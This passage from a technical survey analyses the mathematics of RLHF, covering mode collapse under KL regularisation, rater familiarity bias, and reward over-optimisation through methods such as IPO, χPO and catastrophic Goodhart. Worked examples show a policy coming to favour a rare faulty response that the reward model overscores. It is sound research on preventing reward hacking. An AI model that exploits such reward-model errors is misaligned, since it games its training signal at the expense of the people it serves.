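Xiao and colleagues looked for a regulariser, a term added to the reward, that would make the policy match the reward model's preferences on every prompt. They derived a differential equation that any such term must satisfy, and solving it gave −log π(y), up to some less important terms. The average of −log π(y) is the entropy, so the objective becomes E[r(y)] + H(π). Setting its derivative to zero gives

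π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

which is the distribution of people's choices among all possible responses, with no reference model in it. In the notation of SPL, this is α = 1 and β = 0. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

Without the reference model, only low reward scores keep nonsensical strings rare, and these strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. In practice, Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version that applies the matching only to responses resembling natural language. They trained two models with PPO and measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and the distribution that the reward model implies. Compared with standard RLHF, matching reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B (29%) and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B (41%), so most of the mismatch remained.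 The new objective optimises something close to this measure, so the reduction shows that the method works as intended but not whether users would like the answers more.

Matching the proportions of people's preferences is a debatable goal. A restaurant chain needs those proportions if it wants to know how many customers would order a vegan dish, an example from Xiao and colleagues. But someone who asks for a single recommendation may be better served by the dish that most people like.

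### When several answers are equally good

Narrowing can also occur when no response is in the minority. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examine the same target for rewards of any kind, including automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. They show that when two responses have equal reference probability, the ratio of their probabilities under the target grows exponentially with the difference in reward. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about 10^43 times as probable as the other.

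In their second, less obvious case, two responses have equal rewards, so the weights cancel and the target keeps the ratio that the reference model gave them, whatever the value of β. A correct proof that was 1,000 times rarer than another correct proof stays 1,000 times rarer, even if β is lowered to let the policy explore more freely. The result also holds for the reversed KL penalty that GRPO in effect uses.

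When one response has a higher reward and another has a higher reference probability, β determines which is more probable under the trained policy. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a policy with two good regions. One had reward 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had reward 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula makes them equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the policy gave more probability to the common region at β = 0.15 and to the higher-reward region at β = 0.10.

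Their correction, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward instead of the penalty. The developer sets a threshold for a good response and picks one good response z that has a high reference probability. Every other good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

so rarer responses get a larger bonus. Inserting this into the target formula cancels π_ref(y), and all good responses end up equally probable. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards.

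In the simplest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues present the collapse as the natural result of a narrow target, but their formula does not predict it. With equal rewards, the target keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a policy that produces only 1s is narrower than the target unless the original model almost never produced a 2.

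*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation that fits this experiment better. On this account, maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes it. The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Without any penalty, as Xiao and colleagues note, the optimal policy would always give the top-scoring response, even if only 51% of people preferred it. The KL penalty widens this target, so Slocum and colleagues' complaint should be that it widens the target too little at common values of β.

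GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on open-ended chat. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against one reward model and scored its answers to new prompts with another. On the second reward model, the average score was 1.28 for a standard reinforcement-learning method, 1.45 for MARA with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 for MARA with the reversed one, each with a standard error of about 0.1. The standard method scored slightly higher on the reward model used in training. A wider target may have helped the improvement carry over to the second reward model, although one small experiment can't establish this. Variety increased modestly. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 with the standard method to 4.1 and 4.6 with the two versions of MARA, while a measure based on meaning hardly changed. When used to train a model that designs drug molecules, MARA found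 more unique high-scoring molecules within a fixed budget (6,834 against 6,569 in one task), with similar overall diversity.

### When raters favour familiar text

A rival account puts the cause in the preferences themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour text that is familiar and easy to read, as psychologists have long found in other settings, and that this preference gives an advantage to whatever the reference model already produces most often. They write the learned score as

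r(y) = r_true(y) + w · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is how well the response does its task and w is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which does not affect the argument.) The target then becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

A positive w raises the exponent on the reference model above 1. Suppose four jokes are equally good, and the reference model tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Without the bias, the target keeps these proportions. With w = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the exponent is 6, and the target tells the most common joke 84% of the time.

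The two accounts thus make different predictions about equally good answers. A high exponent on people's preferences amplifies differences in quality but doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally good answers, whereas familiarity bias also narrows the choice among them. The accounts overlap in one respect, since the formula divides w by β, so a slight preference for familiar answers has more effect when the penalty is weaker.

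Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated w was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. We can't use these values in the formula above because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is larger in magnitude by a factor of the response's length. HelpSteer's ratings are also on a different scale from Bradley–Terry scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the effect exists but weak evidence about its size. Part of the apparent bias may also be a real difference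 in helpfulness, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and typical text may often be clearer.

Their remedy requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. When asked directly to name a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time and Texas 4.8%. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over states, its stated probabilities were within 0.12 nats (KL divergence) of the frequencies in a large training corpus. Training had evidently not erased the knowledge of the other states. This is compatible with either account of the narrowing, because a request for a list is a different prompt, and each prompt has its own target.

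Whether familiarity bias counts as an error depends on what the preference model is meant to represent. A model that includes raters' taste for the familiar is correct if the aim is to predict their choices, but if the aim is to measure how well a joke works, those choices are biased even before training.

### When a high exponent is right

Slocum and colleagues treat disagreement among raters as something to preserve. Often, though, a prompt has one right answer and people disagree because some of them make mistakes. Suppose each rater independently finds the right answer 80% of the time, and A and B start out equally likely to be right. One vote for A then makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour, a second multiplies them by 4, and a vote for B cancels one for A. A lead of ten votes brings the odds to 4^10 (about a million to one), the same as the target odds at β = 0.1.

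An exponent of 10 therefore treats a preference as if it were ten independent votes for the same side. To produce a lead of ten votes on average, a panel would need about 17 raters who are each right 80% of the time, 100 raters at 55% accuracy, or 500 at 51%. A typical dataset contains tens of thousands of comparisons, but most pairs of responses get only one or a few labels, and the reward model has to infer the rest from similar cases.

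Slocum and colleagues concede part of this. They found that models trained with SPL performed best at temperatures well below the one that would match people's preferences. They suggest noisy labels as one possible reason, since a lower temperature works much like a majority vote. They put the disagreement rate among raters in HH-RLHF at 37%, and note that much of this is thought to be random error. If all the disagreement were random error and every pair were equally hard, each rater would be right about 75% of the time. The target odds for the right answer would then be about 3 to 1 at β = 1 and more than 75,000 to 1 at β = 0.1, and for a factual question the policy at β = 0.1 is clearly better.

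The labels alone don't show which reading applies, because a population in which everyone is right three times in four produces the same comparisons as one in which three quarters of people sincerely prefer A. Asking the same person twice could help, because random errors should change between sittings, unlike settled tastes. In the survey about inequality, more respondents would make the 55% estimate more precise but give no reason to move it towards 100%. If raters share a mistaken belief, their votes aren't independent, and the tenth adds very little to the first.

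The target formula also has the form of Bayes' rule. If the reference model's probability for a response is the prior probability that it is the one we want, and exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to the likelihood of the evidence given that it is, then the target is the posterior. On this reading, β sets how much evidence a unit of score provides, and a narrow target means high confidence about which response we want. GX-Chen and colleagues treat RLHF in a related way, as variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution, here the target, by adjusting a simpler one.

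The Bayesian reading needs care when many responses are good. A posterior over jokes would describe our uncertainty about which joke is the right one, but there is no single right joke. When there is a right answer, a developer who wants the model to be correct as often as possible should have it always give the most probable answer. That makes the output even narrower than sampling from the posterior would.

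### An exponent derived from the labels

In the Bayesian reading, more data should give a sharper posterior, yet developers usually choose β by trial and error. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also argues that β can't behave like an ordinary statistical penalty, which matters less as data accumulate and eventually vanishes. Letting β go to zero in RLHF makes the policy always give the top-scoring response, which is undesirable for a language model, but with β above zero the reference model keeps distorting what the policy learns, however much data there is.

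The paper's way out is to begin with the desired model instead of a reward. It assumes that there is an ideal language model π°, and that people choose between two responses according to

P(A beats B) = π°(A)^γ / [π°(A)^γ + π°(B)^γ]

with γ usually between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives

odds under the desired model = (preference odds)^(1/γ)

so γ takes the place of β. If γ = 0.1, a response that people prefer 80% of the time really is a million times as probable under the desired model. People's choices then reveal its probabilities only faintly, and the exponent of 10 recovers them. If γ = 1, the survey shares are the right answer and an exponent of 10 is far too high.

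The assumption leads to several training methods. One uses the DPO loss with γ in place of β and without the reference model's terms, plus an optional KL penalty. Another minimises the divergence KL(π ‖ π°), which is equivalent to maximising E[r(y)] + γ · H(π). Adding the usual KL penalty gives the RLHF objective with an extra entropy term, which *Beyond RLHF* describes as a correction to RLHF. This objective has the same form as Soft Preference Learning with α = β + γ. With the entropy term, β can shrink to zero as data accumulate, and the policy approaches the desired model instead of collapsing onto one response.

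*Beyond RLHF* proves that the error of each of its methods, measured as KL divergence from the desired model, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons. The proofs assume that the network can represent the desired model and that the comparisons cover the responses it would give. For the method closest to DPO, the bound also contains 1/γ², so it is 100 times as large at γ = 0.1 as at γ = 1, other things being equal, because learning from a weaker signal takes more labels.

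None of this determines γ. Every value fits the same comparisons equally well but implies a different desired model, so choosing γ means deciding how often a good model should give an answer that is preferred, for example, 60% of the time. The decision is easy for a factual question and partly political for the inequality survey. A single exponent for all prompts will be wrong for some of them.

### Why this is not yet over-optimisation

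Suppose that the learned scores are correct, and that the gold reward is the average of those same scores. Lowering β then changes the target's average score, and differentiating with respect to 1/β gives

d E[r] / d(1/β) = Var[r]

where both the average and the variance are taken over responses from the target. A variance is never negative, so the gold reward rises as the exponent grows, until the target has settled on the best responses and the variance reaches zero. In the inequality survey, with the least popular option scored at 0, the average is 0.70 under the uniform reference model, 1.14 at β = 1 and 1.70 at β = 0.1. The last figure is almost the maximum, and nothing in between produces a peak followed by a decline.

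Narrowing the target can still make the model worse on other measures. The share of people whose opinion the model expresses falls, and the chance of solving a hard problem in 128 attempts can fall too. These are good reasons to want a wider target in some uses, but the scores don't measure either quality. If the average gold reward falls as β shrinks while the policy stays at its target, the learned scores must differ from the gold ones.

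## The view that exponential weighting magnifies errors

Every reward model makes errors, most of which do little harm while the policy stays close to the reference model. One explanation of over-optimisation is that exponential weighting makes these errors harmful. If a response's score is too high by δ, the target gives it e^(δ/β) times the correct weight. An error of 2 points multiplies the weight by about 7 at β = 1, and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.1.

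Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) come close to this position in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, and that a different form of penalty would work better. They don't claim that the weighting causes problems when the scores are correct.

### How one rare fault takes over

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives the ordinary one with probability 0.9, the good one with probability just under 0.1 and the faulty one with probability 0.000001. Their true rewards are 0, 2 and −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the faulty response a 4. It therefore predicts that the faulty response beats the good one in 88% of comparisons, although people would prefer the good one in 98%.

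The error would be hard to detect. If labellers compared 100,000 pairs of responses from the reference model, the faulty response would have only an 18% chance of appearing at all. The mean squared error of the scores over the reference model's responses is about 0.00004. The target distribution at different values of β is as follows.

| β | Good | Faulty | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
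|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.003% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.05% | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 0.8% | 1.99 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 18% | 2.36 | 1.28 | 3.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 4.00 | −2.00 | 13.81 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks at about β = 0.31 and then collapses. This is the pattern of over-optimisation, and it arises even though every policy in the table exactly optimises the objective.

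The faulty response becomes the more probable one because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. A response that is a million times rarer than another must score 13.8β points higher to become equally probable. That is 13.8 points at β = 1, but only 1.38 at β = 0.1. In the example, the faulty response overtakes the good one once β falls below about 0.17. If it were 10,000 times rarer still, it would overtake at about β = 0.10, so even extreme rarity gives little protection at the values of β that developers commonly use.

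The example depends on both the error and the steep weighting. If the reward model gave the faulty response its true score of −2, lowering β would only bring the mean true reward closer to 2. If β stayed at 0.5, the error would hardly matter. The argument for blaming the weighting is that developers can choose the form of the penalty but cannot avoid every error.

### When one response always wins

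*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related problem that the log-odds themselves can cause in both RLHF and DPO. If A beats B in every comparison, the odds in A's favour are infinite, and so is the difference in their scores under the Bradley–Terry model. The target then gives B a probability of zero, however large the penalty coefficient β.

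Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples of labels often are. Suppose that people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and only three labellers have compared the two. There is a 51% chance that all three chose A, and a 0.8% chance that all three chose B. In the second case, a policy that fits the data perfectly never gives A, the better response. When a pair has only one label, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%.

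On the log-odds scale, a small gain in the chance of winning near 100% can also count as much as a much larger gain near 50%. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about one point to its score, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues doubt that the second improvement should count for as much as the first.

They expect RLHF to suffer less than DPO in practice. A reward model doesn't output infinite scores, because developers regularise it and it underfits the near-certain preferences. Suppose the difference between two responses' scores stops at 3 points, which predicts a 95% win rate. At β = 0.1, exponential weighting still turns that difference into a factor of about 10^13, but a developer can reduce the factor by raising β. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it has to rely on early stopping or on the limits of what the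 network can fit.

This argument is more about the log-odds than the exponent 1/β, since infinite odds raised to any positive power are still infinite. It also depends on an error in the learned preferences, since never answering B does no harm if everyone really prefers A. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore describe the problem as overfitting.

### Replacing the log-odds with the chance of winning

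Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), keeps the KL penalty but replaces the log-odds with the plain probability of winning, one of the alternatives in Zhang and Ranganath's family of objectives. The policy maximises its average chance of beating an opponent from a fixed distribution, minus β times the KL divergence. A response's weight in the target is therefore e^(p/β), where p is its average chance of winning. Since p lies between 0 and 1, no response's weight can exceed another's by more than a factor of e^(1/β). Suppose that A now always beats B in the earlier case. The reference model produces A and B equally often and also supplies the opponents, so A wins 75% of the time on average and B wins 25%. The target answers A 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1. DPO's target would always answer A at either value of β.

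IPO needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each stored comparison it minimises

( log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )²

so the winner's log density ratio should exceed the loser's by 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1. The loss rises again if the gap grows beyond that, whereas the DPO loss always falls a little further as the gap widens. When labels disagree, the preferred gap is an average. If A wins 80% of its comparisons with B, four fifths of the labels call for a gap of 5 nats and one fifth for −5, which averages to 3.

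Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on toy problems without a language model. One problem had three actions and one comparison for each pair. The first action beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose the first action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. In another test, one action never won a comparison. DPO reduced its probability to zero, again regardless of β, while IPO reduced it by an amount that depended on β. These results confirm the argument in the setting they derived it for, but don't show how much the problem matters in a large network trained for one or two passes over the data.

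IPO's limit of e^(1/β) still grows exponentially in 1/β. If we convert the learned scores in the three-response example into chances of winning against the reference model, IPO's target gives the faulty response a probability of 0.003% at β = 0.1 but about 80% at β = 0.01. Bounding the score therefore makes β effective again, but it doesn't protect the policy from an error when β is small.

### Penalising large density ratios

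Huang and colleagues change the penalty instead of the score. Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), modifies one line of DPO. Where DPO uses β log w, with w the density ratio of a response, χPO uses

β (w + log w)

The extra term comes from a second penalty, the χ²-divergence, which is half the average of (w − 1)² over the reference model's responses. With both penalties in the objective, the condition for the maximum becomes

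r(y) = β (w + log w) + constant

The formula behaves much like ordinary DPO when w is small, because the logarithm dominates, but as w gets larger the linear term dominates and w grows roughly in proportion to the score divided by β. If scores span a range R, the density ratio under this target can reach only about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, whereas a KL penalty alone allows about e^(R/β). For a range of 4 points and β = 0.1, these limits are 41 and about 10^17.

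The KL term keeps the formula valid and has little to do with the protection. Under a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula then fails for them. The logarithm from the KL term prevents this, and Huang and colleagues show that their guarantees are unchanged even when the term's weight is small. They also clip the difference between the two responses' terms in the loss, to keep very large density ratios from destabilising the loss.

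The reason for choosing the χ²-divergence is that it limits how much harm an error can do. Developers can measure a reward model's error only on responses like those in the data, which come from the reference model. The new policy produces each response w times as often, so its average error is the reference model's average of w times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √C · (root-mean-square error under π_ref)

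where C, the coverage coefficient, is the average density ratio over the new policy's own responses. It equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence.

In the three-response example, the root-mean-square error under the reference model is 0.006. A policy that always gives the good response has C = 10, so its average error is at most 0.02. A policy that always gives the faulty response has C = 1,000,000, so the bound is 6 points, which is exactly its error. That policy's KL divergence is only 13.8 nats, so at β = 0.1 its KL penalty is 1.4 points, while its χ² penalty is about 50,000.

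### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues use this to bound how far χPO's policy can fall short of any other policy one might compare it with. Leaving out constants, the shortfall in true reward is at most

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε² / β

C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, and ε² is the mean squared error of the learned score differences on pairs from the reference model. With n comparisons, ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second term is the performance lost to too much caution, and the third is the performance lost to over-optimisation. The best β balances these two terms, which makes the total proportional to √(C/n).

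C is measured for the comparison policy alone, so if the data cover some good policy well, χPO will do nearly as well as that policy, however badly the reward model misjudges responses that the data do not cover. For DPO and ordinary RLHF, the known guarantees depend on the largest C of any policy that the network can represent, which can be enormous. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that over-optimisation happens at least partly because the algorithms use the data badly, and not only because there is too little data.

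The χPO paper supports the claim with an example in which DPO fails. A safe response has reward 0.5 and reference probability 0.5. Two rare responses each have reference probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and one has reward 1 and the other 0. All remaining responses have reward 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does and β is below 1/(2 ln n), DPO gives at least about half of its probability to the rare response with reward 0. With n = 1,000, the best β for DPO in this example is about 0.14, and the policy's expected reward is 0.03 lower than that of always giving the safe response. For χPO at β = 0.05, the shortfall is 0.003. In a more elaborate version of the example, DPO fails at every β.

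The same case could explain DPO's known tendency to lower the probability of both responses in a pair. When β is small, the probability moves to the rare response that no labeller has seen, and every response in the data becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

The guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the comparisons come from the reference model, and that the network can represent χPO's target. The full bound also contains factors that grow exponentially with the range of the true rewards. For a range of 4 points, its leading term includes a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, so the bound is too loose to be much use for datasets of ordinary size. Huang and colleagues also prove that, without the Bradley–Terry assumption, no algorithm can offer a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy, even if it has to choose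 between only two possible sets of preferences.

### Equal β is not equal strength

The third term of the bound grows without limit as β falls, so χPO postpones the failure. The three-response example shows by how much.

| β | Faulty share, KL penalty | Mean true reward, KL penalty | Faulty share, χPO's penalty | Mean true reward, χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.90 | 0.0004% | 0.41 |
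| 0.3 | 0.8% | 1.95 | 0.001% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | −2.00 | 0.003% | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | −2.00 | 0.2% | 1.99 |
| 0.00001 | over 99.99% | −2.00 | 20% | 1.20 |
| 0.000002 | over 99.99% | −2.00 | over 99.99% | −2.00 |

Under χPO, the faulty response's share grows only in proportion to 1/β over most of this range, so dividing β by ten makes the response ten times as common. If β keeps falling, the model still eventually produces the faulty response most of the time.

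The table also shows why comparing the two methods at the same β is misleading. At β = 0.3, χPO's target is worse than the KL target because its stronger penalty limits the good response to at most half the time. But χPO's target at β = 0.00001 is almost the same policy as the KL target at β = 0.2. Both give the faulty response about a fifth of the time, at a KL divergence of about 4 nats. A fair comparison uses each method's best β or policies with equal KL divergence.

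On that basis χPO still has two advantages in the example. Its best mean true reward is almost exactly 2, against 1.95 for the KL penalty. Its mean true reward also stays above 1.9 from β = 0.1 down to 0.0001, whereas with the KL penalty it does so only in a narrow range around 0.3. A developer who doesn't know the right β is therefore much less likely to choose a very bad one with χPO.

### Testing χPO on summaries

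Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries with human comparisons. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model already trained to imitate summaries, and used GPT-4o to judge the trained models' summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the comparisons.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
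|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The large difference at β = 0.005 agrees with the theory's prediction that DPO breaks down at small β while χPO tolerates it. But χPO's policy also stayed much closer to the reference model in KL divergence at the same β, so part of the difference comes from its stronger penalty. Both methods do best in the table at β = 0.05 and one epoch, where their results are statistically indistinguishable. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is easier to use safely, but weak evidence that it produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

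The rows for β = 0.05 also count against an explanation that relies on the exponent alone. The exponent is 20 in all three DPO runs, yet the win rate falls from 56% to 38% as the number of epochs increases. Something other than β must change during the extra epochs, such as the preferences the network has learned or how close it has come to fitting them. χPO's win rate also drops by about 8 points between the second and fourth epochs.

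### Errors with heavy tails

In the three-response example, a large enough β keeps the fault under control. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a kind of error for which no β is large enough. It writes the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and considers how often very large errors occur under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. Light-tailed distributions, such as the normal distribution, lack this property.

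If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues construct such a policy by picking a very high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses scoring above it to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. These responses add at least c points to the average reward but remain so rare that the policy hardly changes.

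Suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³. With t = 1,000,000 and c = 10, the new policy gives such a response about once in 100,000 responses. The average learned reward rises by at least about 10 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the same gain would require about 10 nats.

The true reward barely changes, because the policy behaves as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000. More precisely, if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference model's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when the proxy reward grows without limit but the true reward does not improve.

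This is the extreme case of exponential weighting. For a heavy-tailed reward, the constant Z in the target formula (the reference model's average of exp(r/β)) is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum and the target does not exist. A penalty on large density ratios would help, because the policy in the example above has a coverage coefficient of about 100 million even though its KL divergence is tiny.

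The same failure can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that draws responses at random from the reference model and keeps only those scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward again returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises. This method doesn't use exponential weighting, so very heavy tails would be a problem for almost any strong optimisation of the score.

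The theorems also prove only that such policies exist. In the example, the reference model gives a response scoring above 1,000,000 about once in 10^18 attempts, so a policy learning from its own samples would almost certainly never produce one. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on KL divergence. Once the average reward is large, a policy can increase it further within that limit by making its rare exploits more extreme, even if its other responses get worse.

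### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The result on Llama's texts matters more, because a reference model generates sentences rather than random tokens.

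Sampling can easily miss very rare responses, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored only a few points above average and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a large gain in reward at a small KL divergence.

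These tests cover two older models, and the search examined a negligible fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They also measure the tail of the reward, not of the error, although two heavy-tailed parts would rarely add up to a light-tailed reward. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. The practical question is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

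Tail shape is difficult to estimate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, a 2026 paper, gives the standard error of a common estimate, on a scale where zero is an exponential tail and positive values are heavy tails. Near zero, the standard error is about 0.1 with 100 observations beyond the threshold and 0.03 with 1,000. Kwa and colleagues' estimate for Starling on random strings was about 0.20 at high values, but it fluctuated with the threshold and came from a method that gives positive values even for light tails. The 2026 paper proposes a stricter protocol, with criteria set in advance, that checks whether the fitted tail describes the data and remains stable as the threshold changes.

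Later experiments have mostly examined what heavy tails would do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, artificially gave rewards heavy tails and, in a separate experiment, attacked reward models through their input tokens. They compared the KL penalty with penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family that includes the logarithm of the coverage coefficient and, as a limiting case, KL divergence. In both experiments, the penalties that respond more strongly to large density ratios reduced the growth of the tail and kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward. This supports changing the penalty if rewards are heavy-tailed, but because the tails were artificial and the attacks deliberate, the experiments don't show how common such rewards are in ordinary training.

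*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for each prompt from rewards between 0 and 1. The index describes how responses cluster near the maximum score, so a high value doesn't imply the unbounded rewards in the theorem. Bounding rewards in this way rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but not the three-response failure, which requires a reward range of only 4 points.

### When magnified errors are harmless

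If the tails are light, magnifying an error need not reduce the true reward at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true reward V and the error X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the target's average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The reason is visible in the weight, which splits into two factors:

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

If X is independent of V under the reference model, the second factor makes responses with large errors more likely but does not change the distribution of V under the target. The true reward is therefore the same as with a perfect reward model at the same β, however much the weighting inflates the errors.

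Yet Gao and colleagues did observe over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true reward are not independent, because features that inflate a response's score also tend to make the response worse. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

The role of dependence can be made exact. Writing U for the learned reward, and taking all averages over the target's responses, the change in the true reward as the exponent grows is

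d E[V] / d(1/β) = Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X)

Without errors, this is the variance formula from before. With errors, the true reward falls only if the covariance of V and X is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of V. If V and X are jointly normal under the reference model, changing β doesn't change their variances or covariance, so as β decreases the true reward either keeps rising or falls from the start. It can rise and then fall only if the relationship between learned and true reward changes as the policy moves. In the three-response example, the true reward starts to fall at about β = 0.31, when the faulty response becomes common enough to outweigh the remaining gain from replacing ordinary responses with good ones.

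## The view that errors in the learned signal are the cause

Many researchers attribute over-optimisation to errors in the learned scores. They argue that the exponent 1/β only sets how far the policy moves, and that responses get worse because errors in the scores move it in the wrong direction. A short calculation supports much of this view for a policy that reaches its target exactly.

### The covariance identity

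Let V again be a response's gold reward and U its learned reward, and let t = 1/β. For a single prompt, the target's mean gold reward is N/Z, where

N = Σ π_ref(y) V(y) exp(tU(y)) and Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(tU(y))

Differentiating with respect to t multiplies each term of both sums by U(y). The quotient rule then gives the covariance formula used earlier:

d E[V] / dt = E[VU] − E[V] · E[U] = Cov(V, U)

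where the averages run over the target's responses at the current β. We can also write the covariance as a sum over pairs of different responses, counting each pair once:

Cov(V, U) = Σ π*(A) π*(B) (V_A − V_B)(U_A − U_B)

A pair adds to the sum if the learned scores rank it correctly and subtracts from it if they rank it wrongly. If the scores rank every pair correctly, lowering β cannot reduce the mean gold reward, so exponential weighting alone cannot cause over-optimisation. This holds even if the score differences are the wrong size. For example, an overconfident reward model that doubles every difference makes the target distribution narrower, but the mean gold reward still rises as β falls.

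The gold reward starts to fall when the wrongly ranked pairs outweigh the rest, counting the size of each mistake and how often the policy produces the two responses. In the earlier three-response example, the reward model gives a faulty response a score of 4 although its true reward is −2, and so ranks it above both of the others. The fall begins at about β = 0.31, when the policy has come to produce the faulty response half as often as the ordinary one. Correcting the faulty response's score to −2 removes the fall.

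| β | Mean true reward, fault scored 4 | Covariance | Mean true reward, fault scored −2 | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 0.49 |
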